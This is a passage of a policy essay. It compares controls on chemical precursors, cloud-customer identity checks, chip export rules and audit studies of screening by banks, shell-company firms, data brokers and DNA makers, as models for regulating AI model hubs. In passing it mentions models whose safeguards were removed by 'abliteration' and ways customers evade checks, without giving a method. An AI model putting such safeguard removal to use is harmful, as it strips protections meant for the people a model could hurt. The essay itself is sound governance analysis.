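These duties mostly don't apply to small purchases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records* sets a threshold for many chemicals and adds up a buyer's purchases over a calendar month. For benzaldehyde, used in almond flavouring, the threshold is 4 kilograms, so a customer who buys 3 kilograms and another 2 later that month has passed the threshold. A company with several branches must also have a system for spotting buyers who spread their orders among them. Sellers don't have to record the domestic sale of a bottle of nail-varnish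 remover, because the threshold for domestic sales of acetone is 50 gallons and the monthly total doesn't apply.

The rules set no threshold for some chemicals, so every transaction in them counts. These include ephedrine and several ingredients of fentanyl, an opioid so potent that a little of an ingredient makes many doses. Some entries cover whole families of substances. The entry for one fentanyl ingredient extends to "its amides, its carbamates, its halides, its salts, and any combination thereof", so a supplier can't avoid the rule by selling a slightly altered version. A control on a model would need similar wording to cover derivatives, but nobody has a test of how much further training turns one model into another that is as exact as the chemical definition of a salt.

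Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports* (2016), sellers must also report orders that involve extraordinary quantities, uncommon methods of payment or delivery, or any other circumstance that makes them suspect an illegal use. They must also tell the DEA about any order from someone whose description the agency has given them, a duty that resembles an exporter's check against the Entity List.

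### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021. It is stricter than the American drug rules because it bans members of the public from buying, possessing or using nine chemicals above set concentrations. Sellers may supply nine others to anyone but must report suspicious purchases.

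Each country can make exceptions to the ban by licensing purchases up to a second, higher limit. For example, anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations of up to 12%, and a country may license individuals to buy it at up to 35%. The European Commission's list of national measures shows 17 countries (including Norway) with a prohibition and eight with a licensing system, in some cases for only a few substances. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain don't specify which approach applies.

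An official deciding on a licence application considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker concentration or another substance would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. The official must refuse if there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years, and the authority can revoke it. A rejected applicant can appeal, unlike the researchers whom Meta refused on Hugging Face. At each sale, the shop checks the buyer's identity and writes the amount on the licence, so the next shop can see how much the buyer has already bought.

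Professional buyers don't need a licence, but the seller must ask for the company's name, address, trade and tax or registration number, the intended use, and proof of identity from the person acting for the business. The seller then judges whether the use fits the trade. A hairdresser, for example, has a plausible use for strong hydrogen peroxide but not for ammonium nitrate. The seller may skip these questions if it checked the customer within the past year and the new order isn't very different from earlier ones. It keeps the answers for 18 months.

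The regulation includes a template for the buyer's statement. The buyer promises to use the product only as described and to pass it on only to customers who sign a similar statement. If everyone is honest, each later buyer makes a similar promise. Some AI model licences are meant to bind the makers of derivatives in much the same way.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member country must obtain an end-use certificate from the recipient's government before exporting to a country outside the treaty any chemical on the treaty's third schedule, such as phosgene (a raw material for plastics that was used as a poison gas in the First World War). In the certificate, the recipient's government lists the quantities, the uses and the names of the end users, and promises that nobody will transfer the chemicals again or use them for purposes the treaty prohibits.

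The EU regulation lists five warning signs in a customer:

- being unclear about the intended use
- being unfamiliar with that use, or unable to explain it plausibly
- wanting quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use
- being unwilling to prove identity or address
- insisting on unusual payment, such as large amounts of cash

A seller who becomes suspicious must tell a national contact point within 24 hours, and the contact point must be available day and night. The duty covers attempted purchases, so a seller who turns a customer away must still report the attempt. Otherwise the police would hear only about completed sales, and a refused customer could try another shop unnoticed.

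### What online marketplaces must do

The EU regulation also places duties on online marketplaces, and those duties are the closest legal model for an AI hub. A marketplace here is a service through which buyers and sellers of the chemicals make contracts online. Like Hugging Face, it usually doesn't own what it lists.

The marketplace must take measures to ensure that sellers know their obligations. An AI hub could do the same on its upload page by telling anyone who posts a listed type of model what checks the law requires. The marketplace must also take measures to "help ensure" that sellers of restricted chemicals verify their buyers. The seller still does the checking, but the marketplace might supply a form that requires the buyer to enter a company number and a purpose before the order goes through. Hugging Face's gated repositories already have such a form, but it is optional.

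A marketplace must have procedures, suited to the way it does business, for detecting suspicious transactions. It must report these transactions itself within 24 hours, naming the customer if it can. It may refuse the transaction but doesn't have to. Each country sets its own penalties. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) advise marketplaces, sellers and national authorities.

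These duties depend on sellers who have something to lose. A chemical supplier has premises, a tax number and a business to protect, but the uploader of an abliterated model may have only a username and wants people to download the model. If a law required that uploader to check customers, the hub would have to identify the uploader or do the checking itself.

A newer EU proposal would deal with part of this problem by making marketplaces verify a seller's authorisation before a listing for drug precursors goes live. They would also have to suspend sellers who break the rules and report those without authorisation. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the proposal by 85 votes to four on 4 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The text isn't final, because Parliament still has to negotiate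 with national governments. Under the same rule, an AI hub would have to establish who was posting a listed model before anyone could download it, which is a far smaller task than checking the downloaders.

A law for AI hubs that copied the existing definitions would leave a gap. The explosives regulation covers chemicals that a supplier gives away, so a similar rule could apply to free models. But the regulation defines a marketplace by its "online sales or service contracts", and a free download may involve neither. The law would have to mention free downloads explicitly.

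Marketplaces may also find it easier to meet their own administrative duties than to make their sellers comply. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that European authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces in 2026. Of the marketplaces, 91% had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, but 42% of the listings lacked required information. These products weren't chemical precursors, but any rule that relies on a platform to keep thousands of sellers in line could run into the same problem.

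### Did the controls work?

The best-known evidence comes from a US crackdown in mid-1995 on companies whose chemicals went to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests returned to nearly their old levels within eighteen.

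Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Adam Shostack's blog post *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that the government could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised. The market for open models is also concentrated, because so many of them are on Hugging Face, so action there could have a large initial effect on new downloads. Methamphetamine makers, however, needed more ephedrine for every batch and so had to find new suppliers, while people who already have a model need nothing more from the hub.

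American states later restricted the cold medicines from which small methamphetamine laboratories extracted their ingredients. States acted at different times, so researchers could compare those with restrictions to those that did not yet have them. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter state law that required a prescription for the medicines. They compared methamphetamine prices with an estimate of what prices would have been without the law, and found no effect. They conclude that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, because production may move out of state.

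Other evidence fits that explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* describes a rapid increase in foreign suppliers. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007 and fell significantly in 2008 and 2009, while purity rose. National prices can't isolate the effect of any one policy, but they don't suggest a lasting shortage.

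Having fewer laboratories still benefited the neighbours, because home production causes fires, explosions and contamination. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on deepfake models at the most convenient sites, which would protect some people from casual users even if determined users found another source. It is hard to guess how many people it would protect, since many of the models that Civitai banned reappeared on Hugging Face.

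Illicit drug makers also switch ingredients. In 2026 the European Commission added nine precursors to its drug controls, with effect from 18 September, after the EU's drugs agency (EUDA) assessed them in 2025. Eight are linked to the production of four synthetic stimulants and the ninth to amphetamine (EUDA, 2026). Some suppliers sell "designer precursors", close chemical relatives of controlled substances with no known legitimate use outside research. The proposal before the European Parliament would ban them as a class, with exceptions for researchers, because a list of individual substances always lags behind new ones.

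There is less evidence on explosives precursors. The regulation required the European Commission to report on the regulation's effects by 2 February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission was still working on the evaluation, after a public consultation that ended in June. It had already announced in *ProtectEU* (2025) that it would propose a revision in 2026. Planning a revision before the evaluation was finished suggests that officials already saw problems, but it doesn't show which ones.

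When the European Commission proposed the present regulation in 2018, it acknowledged that under the earlier law some sellers carried out no compliance checks, some countries did not inspect systematically, and several obligations were unclear. Five years later, the Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) reported that the threat from home-made explosives was still high. It cited Europol, the EU's police agency, which had seen less use of TATP, a powerful home-made explosive, and more use of weaker mixtures in 2021. Of the four ingredients Europol gave as examples for these mixtures, two are on the list that requires reporting but not a licence, and a third is on neither that list nor the list of restricted chemicals. Attackers seem to have switched from restricted chemicals to ones that are easier to get, but the decline of TATP had begun earlier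 and could have other causes. If attackers did settle for weaker explosives, that would be a partial success for the rules.

### Chemicals and files compared

The controls on methamphetamine ingredients had their brief effect because of physical facts about chemicals, most of which are untrue of weights and datasets.

| | Precursor chemical | Weights or dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Each batch uses some up | The file is unchanged after any number of uses |
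| Quantity | More output takes more kilograms | One copy is enough for any amount of output |
| Delivery | Someone must ship it, and customs can open the parcel | The buyer downloads it directly |
| Resupply | The buyer has to come back | The buyer never has to come back |
| Passing it on | The giver has less | The giver keeps a complete copy |
| Theft | Stock goes missing | The original stays where it was |
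| Identification | A laboratory can test a sample | Small changes make a file look new to a fingerprint check |

Quantity thresholds are the part of the chemical rules that most clearly doesn't carry over to AI models. The American thresholds cover someone who buys a drum of acetone but not someone who buys a little. A person who downloads an image model gets the same file whether they plan to make one fake image or a million. Computing time grows with the number of images, so a limit on quantity has to apply to computing rather than to the download.

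Download limits could still help with datasets if the danger comes from having a large part of a collection. A laboratory studying one virus has little reason to copy records on 500 others, so the limits that Bloomfield and colleagues propose make sense.

The American rule for ephedrine suits models better because it has no threshold. It would require identifying everyone who downloads a listed model, which is tolerable only if the list is short. The EU regulation covers 18 substances, while Hugging Face has millions of models, so a government would have to choose a few dozen to list and keep track of their derivatives.

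Identifying buyers, as the precursor rules require, also makes sense for a small class of AI models. So does the EU's requirement that buyers state a use that fits their trade, although this safeguard is weak because nobody checks the statement. Regulators could send undercover buyers to test whether a hub was applying the rules. Many people who want a biological model could do their work through hosted access or with a less capable version, so a reviewer could ask, as the licence official does, whether something weaker would do and why they need the weights.

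A shared licence might work better than separate forms for every model. A researcher could pass one thorough check and use the licence on any hub, and an authority could end the researcher's access to all hubs at once by revoking it. Unlike a chemical buyer's licence, it couldn't keep a running total of what the holder has obtained, because a person approved for one download can make further copies without reporting them.

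Only some of the warning signs used to report suspicious chemical purchases would work for model hubs. A hub can notice a customer who refuses to give a name or can't explain the project. Unusual combinations could be more revealing, such as one account requesting a model with its safeguards removed and a large collection of malicious code on the same day. Signs that depend on quantity or cash are mostly useless for free downloads. A web form also records only the final answer, so a hub can't notice a customer hesitating as a shop assistant can. A hub as large as Hugging Face would produce many false alarms, so somebody would have to be ready to read the reports.

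The EU's statistics are also worth copying. Each year, countries must count suspicious transactions, licence applications and licences issued, with separate figures for online and offline reports, and give the most common reasons for refusing a licence. The same statistics for gated models would show how often authors refuse access.

Loss reports are less useful for datasets. A chemical company that finds stock missing must tell the authorities within 24 hours. When someone copies a dataset from a laboratory's server, the original is still there, so the laboratory may learn of the copying only from its access logs or when the data appears elsewhere. End-use certificates and export inspections for files would both face the problem that nobody can count the copies.

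Interrupting resupply, which had most of the effect in 1995, has only a weak counterpart for AI models. Customers who want a newer model have to come back for it, and the marketplace can check them again. Demand for newer models can be strong, as MiniMax's rush to a new Claude model showed. But a customer who is refused misses only the improvement. If the old model can already write a working exploit or make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, the customer can keep using it for that.

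## What would customer checks by cloud providers add?

People who keep using an old model that is too large for their own computers have to rent bigger ones, usually from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If cloud providers checked their customers, they might catch people whom no marketplace had screened. These checks would miss anyone using a model small enough to run at home.

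### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory. To find their size in bytes, multiply the number of parameters by the bits that store each one, then divide by eight, because a byte is eight bits. People who run models on their own machines often quantize them to 4 bits a number, which gives:

- 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB
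- 1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

At 16 bits, a common format for published weights, the same models need 16 GB and 2,000 GB. Running a model also takes some memory for the text being processed.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can run it | Who would see a rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | Nobody, because the user doesn't need to rent |
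| 70 billion | 35 GB | Two gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each, or one data-centre chip | A cloud provider, if the user rents the chip |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips | A cloud provider, unless the user owns the server |

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, and a wealthy enthusiast could link two of them to run a trillion-parameter model slowly without any cloud provider knowing.

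GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released during the Fable 5 shutdown, is nearer the top of the table. If its 1.51 terabytes of files use 16 bits per number, it has about 755 billion parameters and would need roughly 380 GB of memory at 4 bits. Most people who want to run it privately would have to rent computing power. Making deepfake adapters takes only a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model, has 40 billion parameters and would need about 20 GB at 4 bits, so it might fit on the same card, though quantization could make it less accurate. Cloud providers' checks would miss people who do either kind of work on their own card.

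### Where the idea came from

The first American proposal to make cloud providers check their customers was aimed at foreign hackers rather than AI. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not record their customers' identities at all.

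In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Borrowing from banking, they proposed that providers keep records on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power and report the high-risk ones to the government. One purpose was to close a loophole in export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they couldn't buy. They also pointed out that renting gives a government more control than selling does, because the government can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time, while a chip keeps working after it is sold.

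The scheme was designed for companies developing the most advanced models. Someone who only runs a downloaded model uses far less computing power, so a threshold set to catch those developers would miss most users.

Later that month, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

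### What the 2024 draft would have required

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule published on 29 January 2024, combined the two orders. It covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing on which customers can run software of their choice. Free trials also counted as IaaS. The rule did not treat these companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers.

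A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. Many providers already ask for an email address and a payment method, so some of this would have been routine. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome.

If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify everyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. This resembles the ownership rule for American banks.

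The provider would have collected this information from all customers but verified the identities of only the foreign customers. It could have used documents or other evidence, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Its written procedures would have had to set out when it would refuse or close an account after verification failed, and how an honest customer could correct a mistake. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

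Under this design, a foreign hacker could give an American name and address, and the provider would have to verify them only if it realised the customer was foreign. BIS asked the public whether the information collected would be enough to identify foreign customers. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in June 2026, when it switched off two models for everyone because it couldn't identify the foreign users.

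The AI reports would have gone further. A provider that knew of a covered training run would have had 15 days to tell BIS who the customer was, how many operations the run would take, when it would start and finish, and what chips it used. It would also have reported any thefts in the previous four years and how the customer protected the weights. BIS put off the hardest decision, how large or capable a model had to be before these duties applied.

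Providers could have avoided the identity checks, though not the AI reports, by setting up an approved programme to detect abuse. They would have looked for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The draft favoured companies that cooperated with the police and shared data about threats with other providers. This alternative has some merit, since Anthropic caught the false accounts on its service mainly by watching their behaviour after sign-up.

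BIS expected one identity check to take an employee 20 minutes on average. It estimated the yearly cost to the industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many resellers the rule would cover, so the lower estimate assumed about 25 companies and the upper one 1,837. Even 1,837 companies is far fewer than Hugging Face's 18 million users, and cloud companies already have a billing relationship with most of their customers.

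Critics disagreed about how much the checks would achieve. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but predicted the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identity checks an important step. They wanted BIS to delay the AI reports until allied countries adopted similar rules and to explain more clearly what danger the reports were meant to address.

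BIS had not issued a final version when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the AI reports and for the checks by foreign resellers, but the basic identity checks rested on his own 2021 order. BIS returned to the subject in November 2026 through export controls on chips instead.

### The November 2026 rule

Before November, BIS (2026) already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the BIS advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 left rented computing power outside the export regulations. A Chinese company could therefore use American chips in a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing a licence.

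The rule in force since 19 November 2026, which also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case.

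Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore exceed the threshold.

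Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. The supplier needs a licence to send the chips if it knows about the arrangement. The operator still exceeds the threshold if it splits the customer's work between two linked sites of 500 chips each that share the work as one system. If the operator signs the customer a year after buying the chips, the operator itself needs a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the licence requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

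Data centres that already supplied this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face unspecified export restrictions.

Under the rule, BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. A passport would be of little use, because the operator has to trace ownership through a chain of companies to the final owner. A customer in Singapore, for example, might belong to a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a firm in Beijing. As with other export controls, exporters and operators can't protect themselves by not asking who owns a customer.

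The licence requirement for data centres doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. Chips now need a separate licence to enter Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but BIS exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports.

A related check already applied to some direct sales. One condition of a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China is that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS thus relies partly on the buyer to screen out users BIS itself would refuse.

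None of this restricts downloads. The November rule covers the chips and data centres where a Chinese laboratory might run an open-weight model, but the laboratory can still download the model without a licence.

### Could a check reach a model someone has already downloaded?

A criminal who has downloaded a trillion-parameter model with its safeguards removed and wants to use it for hacking could rent one server with eight H100s.

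If the criminal is an American using an American provider, the 2024 draft would have required the provider to record a name, an address and a payment method, but not to check them. A foreign customer would have had to prove their identity. The provider would not have reported either customer for running a model, because the draft's AI reporting covered only training. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning the downloaded model on hacking examples might have triggered a report if the model was large enough. Removing its safeguards by abliteration probably would not have, since that technique edits the weights directly.

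The November rule covers running models as well as training them, which makes it more relevant to downloaded models. But a server with eight H100s totals about 126,000 units, roughly 1% of the threshold. A Chinese military laboratory could rent one abroad through a subsidiary without the data centre needing a licence, unless the centre supplied much more computing to similar customers. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre companies to comment on how BIS will add up such use.

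An export rule also applies only to chips that leave the United States. The rule targets data centres in third countries, so oversight of a server that an American company buys and installs in Virginia would largely depend on the kind of identity check in the unfinished draft.

The criminal could avoid renting a server by using a company that hosts open-weight models and charges by the token. Customers of such a service can't choose what software to run, so it would probably fall outside the draft's definition of IaaS. The hosting company might rent its servers from a large cloud provider, but that provider would check only the hosting company, not its customers. Hosting companies would therefore need rules of their own alongside those for cloud providers. They are also better placed than cloud providers to notice misuse, because the prompts pass through their systems.

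### What a provider can see

A cloud provider that rents out whole machines knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually doesn't know what the customer runs on them, because the customer installs the software and may encrypt the data, and businesses would object to a provider reading their files. To the provider, an eight-chip server writing malware looks much like one summarising insurance claims.

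Rules can avoid this problem if they are based on the size of a rental and who owns the company, as the November rule mostly is. Size is also a fair indicator of training, because few other activities need thousands of chips working together for weeks. A customer who wants that much capacity normally negotiates a contract, and the provider can ask what the capacity is for. In one of the draft's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose technical specifications the provider knows.

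The size and price of an eight-chip rental give no useful indication of its purpose. The exception for recommender systems creates the same problem for large rentals. A data centre operator can't tell whether the exception applies without knowing what the customer's software does, and a customer who wants to avoid a licence has an incentive to describe a language model as a shopping assistant.

Identity records may still help after an attack. If police trace a break-in to a rented server, a provider with verified records can give them a person to look for, and investigators may find that the same person opened accounts elsewhere. This was the purpose of the 2021 order. The records only help if they are true, and some commenters on an early version of the proposal told Commerce that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

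### Splitting the work and going abroad

A threshold for each customer catches a large training run better than it catches large-scale use of a finished model, because use is easier to split among providers. Someone who wants to run 100 copies of a model at once can rent ten servers from each of ten providers, since the copies don't need to communicate. In training, the chips constantly exchange results, so spreading them among providers makes the work much slower.

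The rules on chemical precursors deal with split orders by adding up a buyer's purchases over a month. Cloud providers could do something similar if they shared records, and the 2024 draft encouraged them to join a consortium that would share data while protecting privacy. They would need a reliable way to recognise one customer under two accounts, which BIS's decision to omit identification numbers would have made harder. Comparing names would not catch people who sell access through pools of false accounts, as the proxy services did with Claude.

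Customers can also switch to foreign providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that imposing reporting duties only on American providers would encourage both good and bad developers to do so. Other commenters made the same point about a provision in the draft that would have let Commerce ban all customers from a particular country.

The November rule partly addresses this, because the duty applies wherever the chip is, so a Japanese or Brazilian operator needs a licence under the same conditions as an American one. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system. But a Chinese cloud company with Chinese-designed chips has little reason to cooperate with Washington, and the rule doesn't require anyone to verify an ordinary customer in France who rents one server.

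### Smaller models and the question of scale

The amount of computing that dangerous work requires is falling. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms soon make any fixed computing threshold out of date. They favour regular revisions by a panel of experts, which could lower the threshold when a new model needs less computing to match an older one. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its thresholds without a full vote in Parliament.

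Revising the threshold helps with training but has a limit for running models. Suppose the memory needed for a given level of hacking ability halved every year. After seven years, a task that now takes a 500 GB model would take a 4 GB model, which can run on a laptop. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but every cut would subject more honest customers to checks, and the checks would still miss anyone who doesn't rent computing power.

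Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining customer checks with a registry of chips, limits on chip production and restrictions built into the hardware, because they don't expect the checks to work alone. Their plan is meant to make a worldwide pause in AI development enforceable. It would close many of the gaps, but it needs the agreement of governments that haven't even adopted common identity checks for cloud customers.

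Supporters of cloud checks respond to the problem of shrinking models partly by arguing that the strongest open-weight models at any given time are large. If a new hacking ability appears first in a model that needs a rented server, checks could slow some attackers while software companies repair the flaws that the model can find. The delay is worth more if defenders get the ability early, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5.

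The other reply is that some harms need a lot of computing power even if the model is small. One copy on a laptop can look for flaws in one program at a time, while a group that wants to attack thousands of companies in a week might need hundreds of chips, enough for a provider to notice. Scale matters much less for biological weapons, where a few correct answers might be enough, and hardly at all for someone making fake nudes of a classmate.

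## How often does customer screening catch the people it is meant to catch?

The best evidence of how often screening works comes from researchers who pose as customers and record what sellers ask them. Sellers can't measure their success rate from their own records, because a customer who fools a check leaves the same paperwork as an honest one. Researchers have tested banks, data brokers, makers of synthetic DNA and firms that set up companies this way.

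### Buying an anonymous company

A shell company exists mainly on paper, and criminals use shell companies to hide who owns their money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, wants authorities to be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identity documents.

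For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company, preferred confidentiality and asked which documents they would need. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, and 22% asked for no identity document at all.

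The researchers randomly varied the emails to measure how firms reacted to risk. In the baseline email, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption email, he lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, where bribery is common. In the terrorism email, he worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country that the researchers expected firms to associate with terrorism. In the main international sample, firms offered a company without asking for documents in response to 8.7% of the baseline emails, 8.9% of the corruption emails and 5.4% of the terrorism emails.

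When consultants offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, but the share asking for nothing also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. The offer seems to have made firms lower their standards without abandoning them.

About half the emails in the international sample got no answer. If those count as failed attempts, 8.4% of emails produced an offer with no documents required, so a criminal would need to write to about 12 firms on average to get one. The researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless inquiry, and most ignored that too, which suggests that few had ignored the first email because it looked suspicious. The test measured offers rather than sales, so a firm that asked for nothing by email might still have wanted a passport before it filed the papers.

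American firms did worst. Of those that replied in a separate US sample, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. The same three researchers and Brent Allred reported a similar gap in *Anonymous shell companies*, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance, so high compliance is achievable.

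Governments tightened their rules over the next decade, and the team ran the test again in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails producing an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%. The two rounds covered different firms, so the small rise may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement. One of the main reforms in that period was the public register of company owners. These registers do not check what owners enter, and the British one included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

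### Banks and data brokers

Banks have far more practice at checking customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some looked like a corruption or terrorism risk and others looked innocuous. Whether a company looked risky made little difference to how often banks offered it an account or properly identified its owner.

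The banks were just as indifferent to how much money the customer promised to bring, so greed is a poor explanation. The researchers think banks may be following routines. FATF's president made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that most compliance staff take a "tick-box approach", making sure that forms are correct without looking for the real risks. A marketplace that copied the banks' forms could easily pick up the same habit.

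Data brokers, which compile and sell information about people, are closer to dataset marketplaces. Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, contacted 12 American brokers through a newly registered web domain with a vague name. Five had no check beyond asking for payment details, and the researchers bought data from three of them.

One of the three, Broker 4, wanted to verify the buyers' identity by phone but offered to skip this if they paid by wire transfer instead of credit card, so the check was apparently meant to protect the broker from a bad payment rather than to protect the soldiers. Another, Broker 3, asked to see the buyers' marketing material but dropped the request when they said they weren't planning to contact anyone, even though a buyer who wants soldiers' addresses without planning to write to them has a less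 clear purpose than an advertiser.

The researchers then approached the same three brokers using a .asia domain and a Singaporean IP address, and all three sold to them again. One charged about $1,260 for records on 5,048 service members and veterans, including their home addresses, religion, net worth and credit ratings. The researchers had asked for people near particular bases, including Fort Bragg and Quantico.

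Two brokers objected that the buyers were not a verified company or had no website, and one that sold location data would not supply it for military bases. The researchers also dropped several brokers, for example because they demanded confidentiality agreements, so not all of the nine brokers that made no sale had refused. The researchers paid by wire transfer through Duke University, and both the transfers and the .asia website named the university, so a broker that checked could have found a respectable buyer. The researchers had no evidence that any broker looked at the website. The study also predates the Justice Department's rule on selling sensitive data to countries of concern.

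### Synthetic DNA

In a 2023 test, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled orders that screening should have stopped.

At the time, American companies screened voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), government guidance began in 2010, and an executive order later made screening a condition of federal research funding. A new order withdrew that requirement in 2025. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to a common protocol that closely follows the government's voluntary guidance. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that several screening tools are free and that many companies would like the government to make screening mandatory.

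On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA that is stricter than the 2024 rules, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must verify its customers, check their orders with approved software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them.

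The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter calling for such a law. NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says the funding is uncertain.

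A government could put a similar condition on AI datasets by requiring grant holders to get listed collections only from repositories that check their users. Universities would probably comply. People without grants could still use repositories that don't check users, so the condition would work best for data that isn't available elsewhere.

### What bank checks cost and what they stop

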